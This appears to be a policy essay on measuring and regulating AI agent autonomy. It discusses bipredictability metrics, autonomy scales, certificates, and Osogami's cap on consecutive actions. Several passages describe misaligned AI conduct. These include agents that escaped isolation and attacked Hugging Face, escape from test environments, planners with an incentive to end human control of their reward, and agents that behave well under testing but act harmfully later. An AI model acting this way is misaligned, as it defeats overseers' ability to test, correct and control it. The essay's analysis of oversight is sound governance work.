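However, the shortfall has little to do with how predictable the agent is, since all three machines can have the same P. Suppose the thermostat's room warms up or cools down within one step, depending on whether the heating is on or off. The reading, the switch and the next reading each have 1 bit of uncertainty, and the first two determine the third, so P = 1 / (1 + 1 + 1) = 1/3. Suppose also that the coin flipper can see a lamp that shows the result of each toss. The old lamp state, the new toss and the new lamp state each have 1 bit of uncertainty, and the toss determines the new lamp state, so P is again 1/3. The alternating device with the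 same lamp also has P = 1/3.

All three get the same score because the formula takes the action as given. It measures how well someone who knows the observation and the action could predict the result, but not whether anyone could have predicted the action.

Hafez and colleagues also track two components of the uncertainty and the difference between them:

forward uncertainty = H(S′|S,A)

backward uncertainty = H(S,A|S′)

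ΔH = forward uncertainty − backward uncertainty

Forward uncertainty is high when the observation and action do not determine how the environment responds. Backward uncertainty is high when many combinations of observation and action lead to the same result. Both are zero for the thermostat and the alternating device. The coin flipper has zero forward uncertainty but 1 bit of backward uncertainty, because the lamp shows the latest toss and not the one before it, so its ΔH is −1 bit.

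So ΔH does separate the coin flipper from the others. It works because the definition simplifies to H(S′) − H(S,A). If the agent's observations are as varied at one step as at the next, H(S′) equals H(S), and the expression becomes:

ΔH = −H(A|S)

In steady operation, then, ΔH is the negative of the uncertainty about the agent's action given its observation. This is much closer to what a regulator wants than P is, but apart from its sign it is an ordinary conditional entropy and has the same weakness in how it treats chance.

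The companion paper's definition of agency has this weakness. It requires that H(A|S) be above zero, that actions affect results, and that ΔH differ from zero. The coin flipper with a lamp meets all three conditions, so it counts as having agency. The thermostat fails the first because its observation determines its action.

### The test on 21 trained agents

Hafez and colleagues tested bipredictability on HalfCheetah, a simulation in which an agent learns to make a two-legged robot run forward quickly without wasting effort. At each time step, the agent receives 17 measurements of the robot's body and sets the force at six joints. The researchers trained 21 agents, 11 with one standard method and 10 with another, and then stopped the learning. To calculate the entropies, they sorted each measurement into one of three ranges.

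In normal operation, the agents averaged a P of 0.33 ± 0.02 and a ΔH of −0.56 ± 0.22. By Hafez and colleagues' definition, a negative ΔH means that forward uncertainty is smaller than backward uncertainty. The companion paper interprets it this way, but Hafez and colleagues take it to mean the opposite. If the robot's observations were about equally varied from step to step, the average ΔH also implies roughly 0.56 bits of uncertainty about the agent's action. Some of that uncertainty may arise because the rough sorting into three ranges hides details that the agent could see.

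Each agent then ran for 50 episodes in each of eight trials, making 168 trials in total. From the fifteenth episode on, the researchers disturbed the agent by adding slight noise to its observations or joints, pushing its body, or increasing gravity by 10%. The monitoring system recalculated P, ΔH and the forward and backward uncertainties every 50 steps, using the last 300 steps. It raised an alarm if any of the four moved more than three standard deviations from the agent's normal value. For comparison, the researchers applied the same rule to the agent's reward, the score it had learned to maximise.

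The four measures together detected 89.3% of the disturbances, P alone detected 73.2%, and reward detected 44.0%. The median delay was 42 measurements (about 2,100 steps) for the four measures together and 184 measurements (about 9,200 steps) for reward.

These rates probably include some false alarms. Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separately test how often undisturbed agents set off the alarm. A measure that follows a normal distribution strays more than three standard deviations from its average about once in 370 measurements. Each trial had about 700 measurements after the disturbance began, and a single stray one counted as a detection. Using four measures gives more chances for a false alarm than using one. Comparing P alone with reward is fairer, and P still did considerably better.

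### Pendulums and conversations

The companion paper also reports results for a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another. In 600 simulations, P averaged about 0.47, close to the maximum, and ΔH was almost zero. Hafez and colleagues attribute the running robot's lower P of 0.33 to agency.

At least part of this has a simpler explanation. A pendulum takes no actions, so the denominator of its formula has only two terms, H(S) and H(S′). If a perfectly predictable system has P = 1/2, and someone adds an "action" that merely copies its state, the denominator grows from two equal terms to three and P drops to 1/3, even though the system is no harder to predict.

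The double pendulum is also a standard example of chaos, yet P did not fall in the more chaotic simulations. The researchers recorded the pendulum's state 1,000 times per second, and even a chaotic system changes little in a thousandth of a second. It could still be very hard to forecast where the pendulum will be in a minute. P would therefore be of limited use to a regulator who wants to know what a booking agent might do in the next 24 hours.

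In a third experiment, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, held long conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The researchers treated the conversation so far as the observation, the small model's reply as the action and the larger model's next message as the result. They calculated P from how often each token appeared, and Hafez and colleagues report an average P of 0.275. When the researchers inserted contradictions, sudden changes of topic or irrelevant remarks, the measures detected every one.

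P correlated with the texts' similarity in 29 of 34 test conditions, but with another model's ratings of their quality in only 15. P seems to depend more on wording than on meaning. This is a serious limitation for an agent that can spend money, since "book the room" and "cancel the room" differ by one word.

Hafez and colleagues offer bipredictability as a way to monitor the reliability of agents in use, and their evidence supports that use better than it would support a legal threshold. Their system compares each agent with its own normal values and treats a change in either direction as a warning. They acknowledge that the absolute values depend on the number of ranges and the length of the measuring period, so a law that set a minimum P of 0.3, for example, would mean little unless it specified both. Entropies are also difficult to estimate for an agent that reads web pages.

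### How the measures rank four systems

We can compare the thermostat, the coin flipper with its lamp, the chess program that stores nothing between moves, and the booking agent. We assume that the booking agent picks its words partly at random and keeps private notes that affect what it does next.

The booking agent ranks first on most of the measures largely because it has more possible states, actions and observations than the others, and entropy in bits tends to grow with the number of possibilities. The ranking seems right, but a program that wrote random poems and saved them could score just as high on the first measure in the table.

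Bipredictability is different because it is a fraction. The chess program probably scores highest, since most of the board stays the same from one turn to the next. Suppose the uncertainty at each turn is 40 bits for the position, 5 for the program's move and 3 for the opponent's reply. Then P = 37 / (40 + 5 + 40), or about 0.44, compared with 0.33 for the thermostat and the coin flipper. The booking agent probably scores lowest, because so much of a new web page can't be predicted from the previous page and the agent's last click.

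| Measure | Highest score | Reason | What could change the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the next state | Booking agent | Its notes and random choices allow many next states | With no private notes and no randomness, it would score zero and the coin flipper would come first |
| Autonomy (Bertschinger and colleagues) | Booking agent | Its notes shape its next state, while the other three score zero | If its notes and random-number generator counted as environment, all four would score zero |
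| Empowerment | Booking agent | Ten letters typed into a form that it can read back carry up to 47 bits, while a choice among 32 chess moves carries at most 5 | If it could only answer yes or no, the chess program would come first |
| Bipredictability | Chess program, probably | The board changes little between turns | Recording the observations more or less finely |
| Forward uncertainty | Booking agent | Other customers and websites affect what it sees next | On an unchanging test website, the chess program would come first because of its opponent |
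| Backward uncertainty | Booking agent | Many different pages and clicks can lead to the same error message | If every result page listed all the earlier steps, its score would fall to zero |

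## Scales of autonomy and what their top level picks out

Calculating an entropy requires detailed records of what an agent observes and does. A graded scale needs much less. It describes a few ordered levels in words and places a system at the level whose description fits. A legislature can then apply a rule to systems at or above a certain level. The level numbers give only an order, so a system at level 4 is not twice as autonomous as one at level 2.

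The best-known example is the scale for self-driving cars from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. At level 0 a person does all the driving. The car assists with one function at level 1 and with several at level 2. At level 3 it drives itself under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. A level 4 car needs no driver under specific conditions, and a level 5 car needs none anywhere. The steps up to level 4 reduce the driver's role, while the step to level 5 widens the range of roads and weather. Researchers have adopted similar levels for AI agents but disagree about what should increase from one level to the next.

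### Scales of human involvement

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by the role that the user plays. For the booking agent, the levels would look roughly like this:

- **Level 1, operator:** The user searches and books, and the agent helps when asked.
- **Level 2, collaborator:** The user and the agent divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it.
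- **Level 3, consultant:** The agent plans the trip and asks about preferences along the way. The user can send comments but may be unable to take over.
- **Level 4, approver:** The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something that requires approval, such as paying.
- **Level 5, observer:** The user can read the agent's log and switch it off, but cannot otherwise influence it.

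The model, the tools and the websites can be the same at all five levels. Level 5 therefore identifies agents that nobody can steer, whatever they can do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang give the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the SAE's levels instead. An A.0 agent can act only as its principal (whoever directs it) dictates. An A.1 agent can perform one task by itself, an A.2 agent can perform a range of tasks, and an A.3 agent can perform most tasks, though it still needs the principal's input for critical decisions. An A.4 agent performs all tasks independently in certain circumstances, and an A.5 agent performs all tasks without oversight or control.

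This scale combines the range of tasks with the lack of oversight. The two usually increase together in cars, but not in office software. A program that pays invoices unattended fits A.1, because it has only one task, and also A.5, because it performs all its tasks without oversight.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel keep autonomy separate from three other dimensions, so each agent gets a profile of four ratings:

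- **Efficacy** combines how much an agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. An agent with limited powers rates E.1 in a simulation, E.2 if it can affect the world only through people, and E.3 if it acts on physical objects directly. An agent with comprehensive control over a physical environment rates E.5.
- **Goal complexity** runs from having no goal to generating new goals without limit.
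- **Generality** runs from mastery of one task to the full range of human cognitive tasks.

The booking agent is hard to place on the efficacy scale, because it pays without a human intermediary but handles no physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using empowerment to measure an agent's impact, with boundaries at 0.33 and 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. But empowerment can exceed 1 bit, as it does for a robot that can step in four directions, so an evaluator would first have to choose a maximum to divide by.

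Kasirzadeh and Gabriel discuss predictability under goal complexity rather than autonomy. They associate the simplest goals with highly predictable responses and more complex goals with less predictable behaviour. On their account, an agent could reach A.5 while pursuing a goal so simple that anyone could predict what it will do.

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) attaches legal consequences to the levels, following two British laws on self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in charge of a car is not criminally liable for how it drives while it is driving itself. A 2018 act protects that person from civil claims, and insurers compensate victims, then seek the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the harm.

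Interface would similarly hold users liable for agents at levels 1 to 3 and shift liability towards developers at levels 4 and 5. An agent's level would depend on how broad its tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and how much access it has to the outside world. Strict liability might be appropriate at level 5, which would give developers a reason to add approval steps that keep their agents at a lower level. Under this scheme, the man whose agent made the Davos deal while he slept would probably have a good case that its developer should share the cost.

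This arrangement could also reward carelessness, since users might escape liability by choosing the most autonomous agent available. Interface therefore argues that users should keep some responsibility even at level 5. A harder problem is establishing who is in control. A driver controls a car by steering, accelerating and braking, but Interface leaves open what the equivalents would be for an agent. British regulators must also authorise self-driving cars before anyone uses them, while agents need no such authorisation.

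Interface describes the outcomes of agents at levels 4 and 5 as "less predictable". But it assumes this because their tasks are broad and their environments are open, and does not propose to measure predictability.

### Scales that include predictability or the environment

Simmler and Frischknecht (2020), in *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, separate automation from technical autonomy, which the SAE's scale combines. Their five levels of *automation* describe how decisions are divided between people and machines, from a machine that only advises, through machines that need approval or that people can veto, to one that acts independently. Their five levels of *technical autonomy* describe the machine itself.

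Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, give a six-level version of the technical scale:

1. A *deterministic* system always gives the same output for the same input, and its supervisor can see how it does so.
2. A *non-transparent* system is also deterministic, but its supervisor cannot see how it works.
3. An *indeterministic* system can give different outputs for the same input.
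4. An *adaptable* system also learns while it operates.
5. A *cooperative* system can also change how it interacts with its environment with help from people or other agents, for example by adding a new source of input.
6. An *autopoietic* ("self-making") system can also modify or copy itself.

Determinism is only one kind of predictability, and ranking systems by it gives some odd results. A thermostat would be at level 1, and a chess program that always plays the same move in the same position would be at level 2. A machine that tosses a coin would outrank both at level 3, although it is harmless.

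The definitions also leave a gap, because they require every system from level 3 upwards to be transparent. Agents built on language models are usually both opaque and partly random, so none of the six levels describes them. An evaluator could ignore the transparency requirement, but would then be using a different scale.

Gipiškis and colleagues argue that each level has all the risks of the levels below it and some new ones. They list escape from an isolated test environment as a risk of level 6, the top level. But an agent does not need to modify or copy itself to find an unguarded route to the internet, so a rule for level 6 could easily miss agents that escape.

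The INSYTE framework has no top level. Porter, Calinescu, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *INSYTE*, rate systems on eight dimensions, which the University of York displays as a diagram with eight spokes:

| Category | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| System design | Underspecification, adaptiveness |
| Functionality | Breadth, depth |
| Operating environment | Diversity, dynamism |
| Independence from human control | Independence from intervention, independence from oversight |

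*Underspecification* is a system's ability to achieve its objectives without explicit instructions on how. This is close to the solution autonomy that Reed, Austria and colleagues consider the source of agents' unpredictability. *Adaptiveness* is the ability to achieve objectives despite uncertainty and change. It may make an agent's results easier to predict but its actions harder, as with a strong chess program.

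INSYTE's designers intended it for safety engineering and for communication between the people involved with a system. Eight ratings suit those purposes better than one because an engineer can see whether a problem lies in the design or the setting. A legislature that wanted to use the ratings as a trigger for regulation would have to decide how to combine them, for instance whether a very changeable environment should count as much as a complete lack of oversight.

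The scheme closest to regulation by unpredictability comes from Grieman and Early (2023), in *A Risk-based Approach to AI Regulation*. They ask whether people know and understand a system's inputs, and whether they can foresee the effects of its outputs. This gives four categories:

| | Foreseeable effects | Unforeseeable effects |
|---|---|---|
| **Known inputs** | A program that composes music | A robot that removes weeds, which might turn out to have supplied the soil with a nutrient |
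| **Unknown inputs** | A program that recommends videos | A self-driving car, which might brake too sharply or drive down the steps of a subway station |

The self-driving car's category carries the greatest risk to society, while the music program's category may justify lighter regulation. The amount of human supervision does not directly affect the classification.

Both questions have yes-or-no answers, and experts may disagree on them. Grieman and Early consider the effects of video recommendations foreseeable because the types of harm are easy to distinguish. Gipiškis and colleagues give political polarisation, with recommendation algorithms as a possible cause, as an example of harm that is difficult to predict.

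Foreseeable effects can also be unacceptable. Grieman and Early imagine a robot hairdresser that might stab its customers. The danger is obvious, so the robot does not belong in a category for unforeseeable effects, but they say its manufacturer should perhaps be strictly liable for every injury.

### Assigning a level by procedure

A scale described in words leaves evaluators a lot of room for interpretation, which Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose to reduce with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it is at level 5. Otherwise, it repeats the tasks with more and more help from a user until it reaches the threshold, and the help it needed determines its level.

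The result depends heavily on the threshold. An agent that completes 70% of the tasks alone and 90% with a user's approvals would be at level 5 with a 70% threshold but at level 4 with a 90% threshold. The procedure also seems to measure capability, which Feng, McDonald and Zhang want to keep separate from autonomy. A better model could move an agent up a level even if the developer had not changed when the agent consults the user.

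In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues inspect the code that connects a language model to its tools and users, without running the agent. This costs less than a live test and cannot cause harm. They studied ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Three researchers gave each application a lower, middle or higher score on five attributes, then agreed on a final score.

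Many of the scores depend on particular settings, such as the one in AutoGen that determines whether an agent waits for human input after every step, only at the end, or never. The table shows how many applications received the highest autonomy score on each attribute. It also gives the raters' agreement as Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Attribute | Meaning of the highest score | Applications with that score | Agreement |
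|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | The agent can run any code | 8 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Environment | It can reach both the internet and the computer it runs on | 7 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Its exchanges with other agents have no limit | 3 of 10 | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | It never consults the user | 7 of 10 | 0.65 |
| Observability | It keeps no logs | 0 of 10 | 0.47 |

Two applications, Letta and Langflow, received the highest score on every attribute except observability. GraphRag_Ollama, an application for reasoning about data, did not receive it on any.

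Overall agreement was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial. It was lowest for actions, partly because developers can add custom tools that AutoGen's settings do not show. This is a serious weakness for a regulator, who needs to know what an agent can do as well as whether anyone is watching it. The human-input setting can also mislead, because an agent that consults its user may direct several others that never do.

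Code inspection measures the freedom a developer has given an agent, not how the agent will use it. Two applications with the same code would get the same scores even if one used a much more erratic language model. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect unexpected behaviour that emerges only in use.

*A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (Pittman, 2024) describes an observer who encounters an unfamiliar machine and knows neither its code nor its goals. The observer records the machine's actions and compares them with what a person would do, using a table of human behaviour. The observer measures the difference as an *edit distance*, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other.

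Suppose a person would slow down, signal and turn, while the observed car signals, slows down and turns. Two changes convert one sequence into the other, so the distance is 2. On Pittman's scale, scores below 2 indicate level 1, scores from 2.0 to 2.9 indicate level 2, and so on up to level 5, which covers 5.0 to 5.9. Pittman treats the result as a minimum, because the machine may be capable of more than it has shown.

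The method is theoretical, and Pittman did not rate any systems with it. Its main assumption, that behaviour less like a person's is more autonomous, is doubtful. A self-driving car would score zero if it drove exactly like a careful person, while a remote-controlled car could score highly if its operator were eccentric. The score seems closer to measuring how much a machine would surprise someone who expected it to behave like a person.

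Even for that purpose, the score omits the biggest surprises. The procedure ignores any action missing from the table of human behaviour, and calculates a distance only if the two lists contain the same actions. If a car drove down the steps of a subway station and the table had no entry for this, the score would not reflect it.

### The most autonomous and the most unpredictable

Two systems show how far autonomy and unpredictability can diverge. One is a program that runs every night and pays each of a company's invoices that matches an order. Nobody supervises it, but anyone with the invoices and orders can predict every payment. The other is a research agent that searches the literature and proposes experiments. A scientist directs it and reads every proposal before letting it continue, but often cannot predict what it will propose next.

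| Scale | Invoice program | Research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Feng, McDonald and Zhang | Level 5 | Level 1 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.1 by range of tasks, A.5 by lack of oversight | About A.2 |
| Interface | Low by range of tasks, high by lack of control | High by range of tasks, low by lack of control |
| Gipiškis and colleagues | Level 1 | Level 3 or above, if the evaluator ignores its opacity |
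| Grieman and Early | Lowest-risk category | Probably the highest-risk category, unless supervision makes its effects foreseeable |

The scale based purely on the user's role ranks the invoice program first, and the two schemes based on the system's behaviour rank the research agent first. The other two scales combine several criteria, so which system ranks first depends on which criteria the evaluator considers most important.

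Autonomy and unpredictability are still related, because supervision limits how long an agent's surprises can accumulate. If each step is equally uncertain and independent of the others, then:

uncertainty about an unattended run = number of steps × uncertainty per step

Suppose the research agent chooses between two equally likely options at each step. A scientist who checks every step faces 1 bit of uncertainty at a time. If the agent runs for 20 steps unattended, the scientist faces 20 bits, because there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sequences. The invoice program has zero bits per step for an observer who has the invoices and orders, so it still has zero over 20 steps. Removing supervision therefore multiplies the unpredictability an agent already has, but adds none if every step is predictable.

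The result may still be predictable, since an agent that notices and corrects its mistakes could reach the same hotel booking by many different routes.

The most autonomous systems can also be the most unpredictable. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked without anyone approving their actions and surprised even the people who investigated them. A rule for level 5 systems would probably have covered them, but it would also cover the invoice program and miss the research agent.

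Missing the research agent may be acceptable if the scientist can really recognise a dangerous proposal and stop it. But Feng, McDonald and Zhang warn that users may approve requests without paying attention, and that an agent that can do something harmful after a single click of approval may be about as risky as one that needs no approval. Their levels record whether a person has a chance to intervene, but a regulator would also need to know how often that person notices a problem.

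Researchers have not settled on one way of grading autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, September 2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, finds that the term "agent" still lacks a standard definition. It describes scales based on an agent's tasks, its role, and its user's role. It also includes a four-level scale from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs from systems that only make recommendations to systems that act without human involvement.

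The compendium lists autonomy as one of five dimensions, alongside interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. Predictability comes under learning and adaptation, and means only how reliable an agent's confidence in its own output is. One of its three measures is *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and actual success. An agent that gave itself a 50% chance on every task and succeeded half the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help anyone predict which tasks it would fail.

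Lassiter and Bent also report that no fully autonomous AI agents are operating yet. Their claim makes sense only if full autonomy requires a wide range of abilities, since people already leave many simple agents unattended.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents. Their main reason is that the risks to people increase as users give up more control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who cite this position, write that autonomy is valuable because it saves human effort, but that an agent can gain it only if people direct or oversee it less. At the top level of autonomy, the principal has lost all control.

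Errors also accumulate when nobody corrects them. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one such error over 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A person who checked the work every ten steps might catch many of these errors before later steps relied on them.

Someone might accept the extra risk of full autonomy if it made agents much more useful, so supporters of a ban also have to show either that agents with some human control would provide most of the same value, or that the harm could be too great for any benefit to justify. The first claim seems plausible for the booking agent, because a user can approve a payment in a few seconds. It is less plausible for an agent that has to respond to a cyberattack within milliseconds.

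Other researchers support weaker versions of the ban. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless an agent's effects are wholly contained, it is robustly aligned (it reliably does what people want) and its capabilities are significantly limited. Gipiškis and colleagues recommend that companies supplying general-purpose models advise customers against using them to build highly autonomous systems, or even forbid it, unless the builders can verify that adequate supervision and controls are in place.

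Feng, McDonald and Zhang reply that autonomy is a design choice, which developers can match to the task. Level 1 suits high-stakes work that requires expertise, while level 4 suits work with many minor decisions. They accept that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. But they would allow it in a closed environment, or where human intervention would make the results worse, for instance because the information is too complex for people to understand.

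Both sides oppose most uses of full autonomy, but they differ over whether to ban it in general or decide case by case. A general ban that defined "fully autonomous" only as unsupervised would prohibit the harmless calculator agent. Adding a condition about what the agent can do or where it operates would solve this problem, but the ban would then no longer depend on autonomy alone.

A case-by-case approach needs somebody to check the developer's decisions. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose "autonomy certificates", in which an independent body sets the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it does not exceed that level, and the independent body would run its own tests. Each certificate would cover only a particular model, set of tools and environment, so giving the booking agent a new payment method would require a renewal. The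 exception for closed environments would need especially careful checks, because OpenAI also believed that its agents were isolated.

An agent's level may also change while it is working, for example if a user who has been approving each purchase tells it to stop asking. Engin and Hand (2025) argue in *Toward Adaptive Categories* that fixed levels of autonomy are increasingly insufficient on their own for this kind of reason. They propose tracking how decision authority, autonomy and accountability shift between people and AI systems over time. For the booking agent, that could mean recording who authorised each payment, and reviewing the agent's certificate if the share of payments the user authorised fell sharply.

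## Proposals to cap autonomy by a number

People can disagree about what "level 4" means in a certificate that limits an agent to that level, so some researchers would set a numerical limit instead. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, would count an agent's actions. Boddy and Joseph would measure its "agency" from activity inside the model. *The Accountability Horizon* calculates how autonomous a system can become before no one can fairly be blamed for what it does. All of these are more permissive than an older proposal to ban developers from building certain agents.

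### A ban on long-term planners

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes forbidding developers to build sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents* and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them. The paper defines such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to best serve a given goal over a long period, according to Kraus, host of the Center for AI Policy Podcast, who interviewed Cohen in September 2024.

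The argument is clearest for *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns to choose the actions that earn it the most reward, a score its developers control. If the developers might withhold the reward, an agent that is better than people at long-term planning has a strong incentive to end human control of the reward if it gets the chance. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal this incentive, because a capable agent may recognise that it is being tested and behave well.

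A chess program that searches for a win many moves ahead arguably fits this definition, so the ban depends heavily on the words "sufficiently capable". Cohen told Kraus that regulators should list the abilities an agent would need to escape human control, then estimate the resources required to train such an agent. The likely proxy is training compute, which Cohen called crude. The suggested threshold was ten to a power in the twenties, or perhaps the thirties. Cohen expects the ban to cover some harmless systems, but would exempt pure imitators of human behaviour and relax the ban once researchers know how to make capable planners safe.

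Cohen has also designed an agent that would not need such a ban. It works in a sealed room with one person and is designed to maximize only the reward it receives before the door opens, so it has no incentive to influence anything outside. But an inspector would have to verify the agent's objective, which is much harder than counting its actions.

### Counting consecutive actions

Osogami accepts that long-term planners are dangerous but would regulate how long they act without human involvement. Designers can leave obviously dangerous actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, off the list of things an agent can do. Taking a few of the remaining actions in a row is probably not much riskier than taking one, but nobody can be sure that this holds for thousands or millions of actions that an agent has optimised to achieve a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives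 a reason to worry about long sequences in particular: an AI's plan for taking control of humanity would probably be complex and take a long time.

Safety researchers usually approach this problem through the environment. They mark some of its states as unsafe and try to keep the agent out of them. This works in a simulated grid, where a program can list every square, but nobody can list the states of the world that lead to a catastrophe. Osogami removes them from the rule as follows:

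1. The next state of the environment depends on its present state and on the agent's action.
2. The present state depends in the same way on the one before. Working backwards, the final state depends on the starting state and all the actions since.
3. Nobody can fully observe the starting state either. So the rule ignores it, and requires a sequence of actions to be safe from any starting state that would normally occur without the agent.

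This is very strict, because the same payment of 400 euros can be trivial for one user and ruinous for another. Osogami suggests that the starting state may matter little in practice, since its influence fades over time in ergodic processes, but concedes that real environments are rarely ergodic. Ergodic processes are also an awkward model for catastrophes, because under the usual definition they can always get from any state to any other, and humanity can't come back from extinction.

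The rule calls a sequence of actions "acceptable" if its risk of causing human extinction or an irreversible global catastrophe is low, and "strongly acceptable" if that risk is very low. Once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions are strongly acceptable, Osogami treats sequences of T actions as acceptable, and agents may take T actions in a row. An agent that needs more must consult a person and continue under careful supervision. If agents use the new limit for some time without trouble, the regulator can upgrade sequences of T actions to strongly acceptable and allow T + 1, so each increase in the limit requires new evidence.

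A developer would file three documents. For the booking agent, they might contain the following:

- **Action space:** The agent may search, open a page, fill in a form, send an email and pay.
- **Autonomy limit:** It may take 30 actions before a person intervenes. Emails, payments and submitted forms count, but steps of internal reasoning do not.
- **Safety evidence:** The developer supplies test results and the records of earlier bookings that took up to 29 actions.

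A regulator would review the documents and decide whether to allow the agent. The limit would depend on the type of agent, so one that controls physical devices might get a lower limit than one that writes reports. Osogami suggests that the agent could keep its own count and shut down at the limit, with legal penalties for companies that break the rules. But an agent that might misbehave is a poor choice to keep the count. The software that connects it to its tools could keep the count instead and refuse any command past the limit.

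When several agents work together, Osogami replaces the sequence of actions with an *action graph*, a diagram of all their actions and how they depend on each other. A graph of N actions is acceptable if all graphs of N − 1 actions are strongly acceptable. A central controller can count the actions, or the agents can report their actions to each other. Osogami has no solution for agents that end up collaborating by chance.

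OpenAI believed that the agents that later attacked Hugging Face were working separately, so a controller would presumably have counted their actions separately too. With a limit of 30 actions each, 1,200 agents could have taken 36,000 actions in total. They could also have combined those actions in a huge number of ways, since even two agents that take ten actions each can interleave them in 184,756 orders.

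### What the limit does to unpredictability

If an agent chooses among k actions at each of T steps, there are k^T possible sequences. With 20 actions and 10 steps, that is 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³. A computer that tested a million sequences per second would need about four months to test them all. Each further step multiplies the work by 20, so 11 steps would take about six and a half years and 12 steps about 130 years. A developer therefore cannot test "all sequences of length T − 1" one by one unless the sequences are very short.

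The same calculation gives a limit on unpredictability. Entropy is highest when all sequences are equally likely, so:

uncertainty about the sequence ≤ T × log₂(k)

For 10 steps and 20 actions, the maximum is 10 × 4.32, or about 43 bits. This holds for any observer who knows the list of actions, however the agent works. Osogami's limit would therefore cap the unpredictability of an agent's actions without anyone having to measure it. But it doesn't show how close an agent comes to the cap. The same limit applies to the invoice program, which has zero bits of uncertainty, and to an agent that picks actions at random, which has about 43. The limit also doesn't cap uncertainty about outcomes, which depends on the environment too.

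The maximum, T × log₂(k), also depends on k, which a developer can partly control. If the developer bundles ten actions into a single command, T falls from 10 to 1 while k rises from 20 to 20¹⁰, and the maximum stays at 43 bits. A limit on T × log₂(k) would therefore be harder to evade this way than a limit on T. It would also account for how much an agent can do with text. Sending a 100-word message is one action, but if each word is chosen from 1,000 common ones, the message can carry about 997 bits, as much as 230 steps with 20 actions to choose from.

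Code is the extreme case, since an agent can write a program that carries out 10,000 commands and then run it with a single command. Osogami answers that an agent is not ready for use if its list of actions is too open-ended for anyone to ensure each one is safe. Taken literally, this would rule out many agents that people already use. Cihon and colleagues found that eight of the ten applications they inspected could run any code.

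### Whether one more action is safe

Osogami supports the step from T − 1 to T with an assumption about smoothness. Let g(z) be an unknown function that measures the danger of a sequence z, with z acceptable if g(z) is zero or less. The assumption is that the danger of two sequences never differs by more than the distance d between them. Suppose a known sequence z₀ has a safety margin of ε, so that g(z₀) ≤ −ε. For any z within a distance ε of it:

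g(z) ≤ g(z₀) + d(z, z₀) ≤ −ε + ε = 0

So z is acceptable. In Osogami's example, the known sequences have up to 1,000 actions, the distance between two sequences is their difference in length, and ε is 1, so sequences of 1,001 actions are acceptable.

The algebra is correct, but the distance between two sequences of the same length is zero, so the assumption makes them equally dangerous. Ten steps towards booking a hotel would be as dangerous as ten steps towards emptying a bank account. A regulator could fix this by letting g stand for the most dangerous sequence of each length. But the assumption would then be that the worst case never gets much worse when an agent takes one more action, which the evidence was supposed to establish.

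The assumption can fail, for example, with a combination lock that opens only after ten correct symbols, each chosen from 20. No sequence of nine symbols opens it, and only one of the roughly 10¹³ sequences of ten does. A tester who tried a million random sequences of ten would have about a one in ten million chance of opening it, but an agent that worked out the combination would open it on the first attempt.

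Osogami also assumes that T − 1 safe actions leave the world in a state from which no single action can cause a catastrophe. The lock violates this assumption too, because after nine correct symbols, one more opens it, although it looks like any other shut lock. Osogami acknowledges that only empirical studies can show whether the assumptions hold.

Two papers give some reason to expect that the danger from real agents rises suddenly with length rather than smoothly, though neither proves it. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* warns that an agent may treat an early mistake as a valid premise for later decisions, so that errors spread through later steps. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* describes AI systems as prone to feedback loops and unpredictable cascading effects.

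An agent that plans ahead could also behave well on purpose during short runs. Cohen and colleagues expect capable planners to do this, and Osogami notes that an agent might act harmlessly until a particular date. Good behavior in runs of length T − 1 is therefore reassuring about ordinary errors, but much less so about strategic agents, the main concern of both proposals.

Microsoft raised a limit of this kind in steps. In February 2023, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a maximum of five turns (one question and one reply each) per session for its new chatbot, because very long sessions had confused the underlying model. Microsoft said that internal testing would not typically have found such sessions. Users wanted longer chats, and Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions* reports that the company raised the limit to six turns five days later. The limit had reached 20 by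 the end of March, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023).

The case shows that a company can apply a numerical limit quickly and that users understand it. However, Microsoft discovered the problem because people had already held the long conversations, which was acceptable because a confused chatbot does little harm. A regulator worried about extinction would have to set the limit before the first failure, without that kind of evidence.

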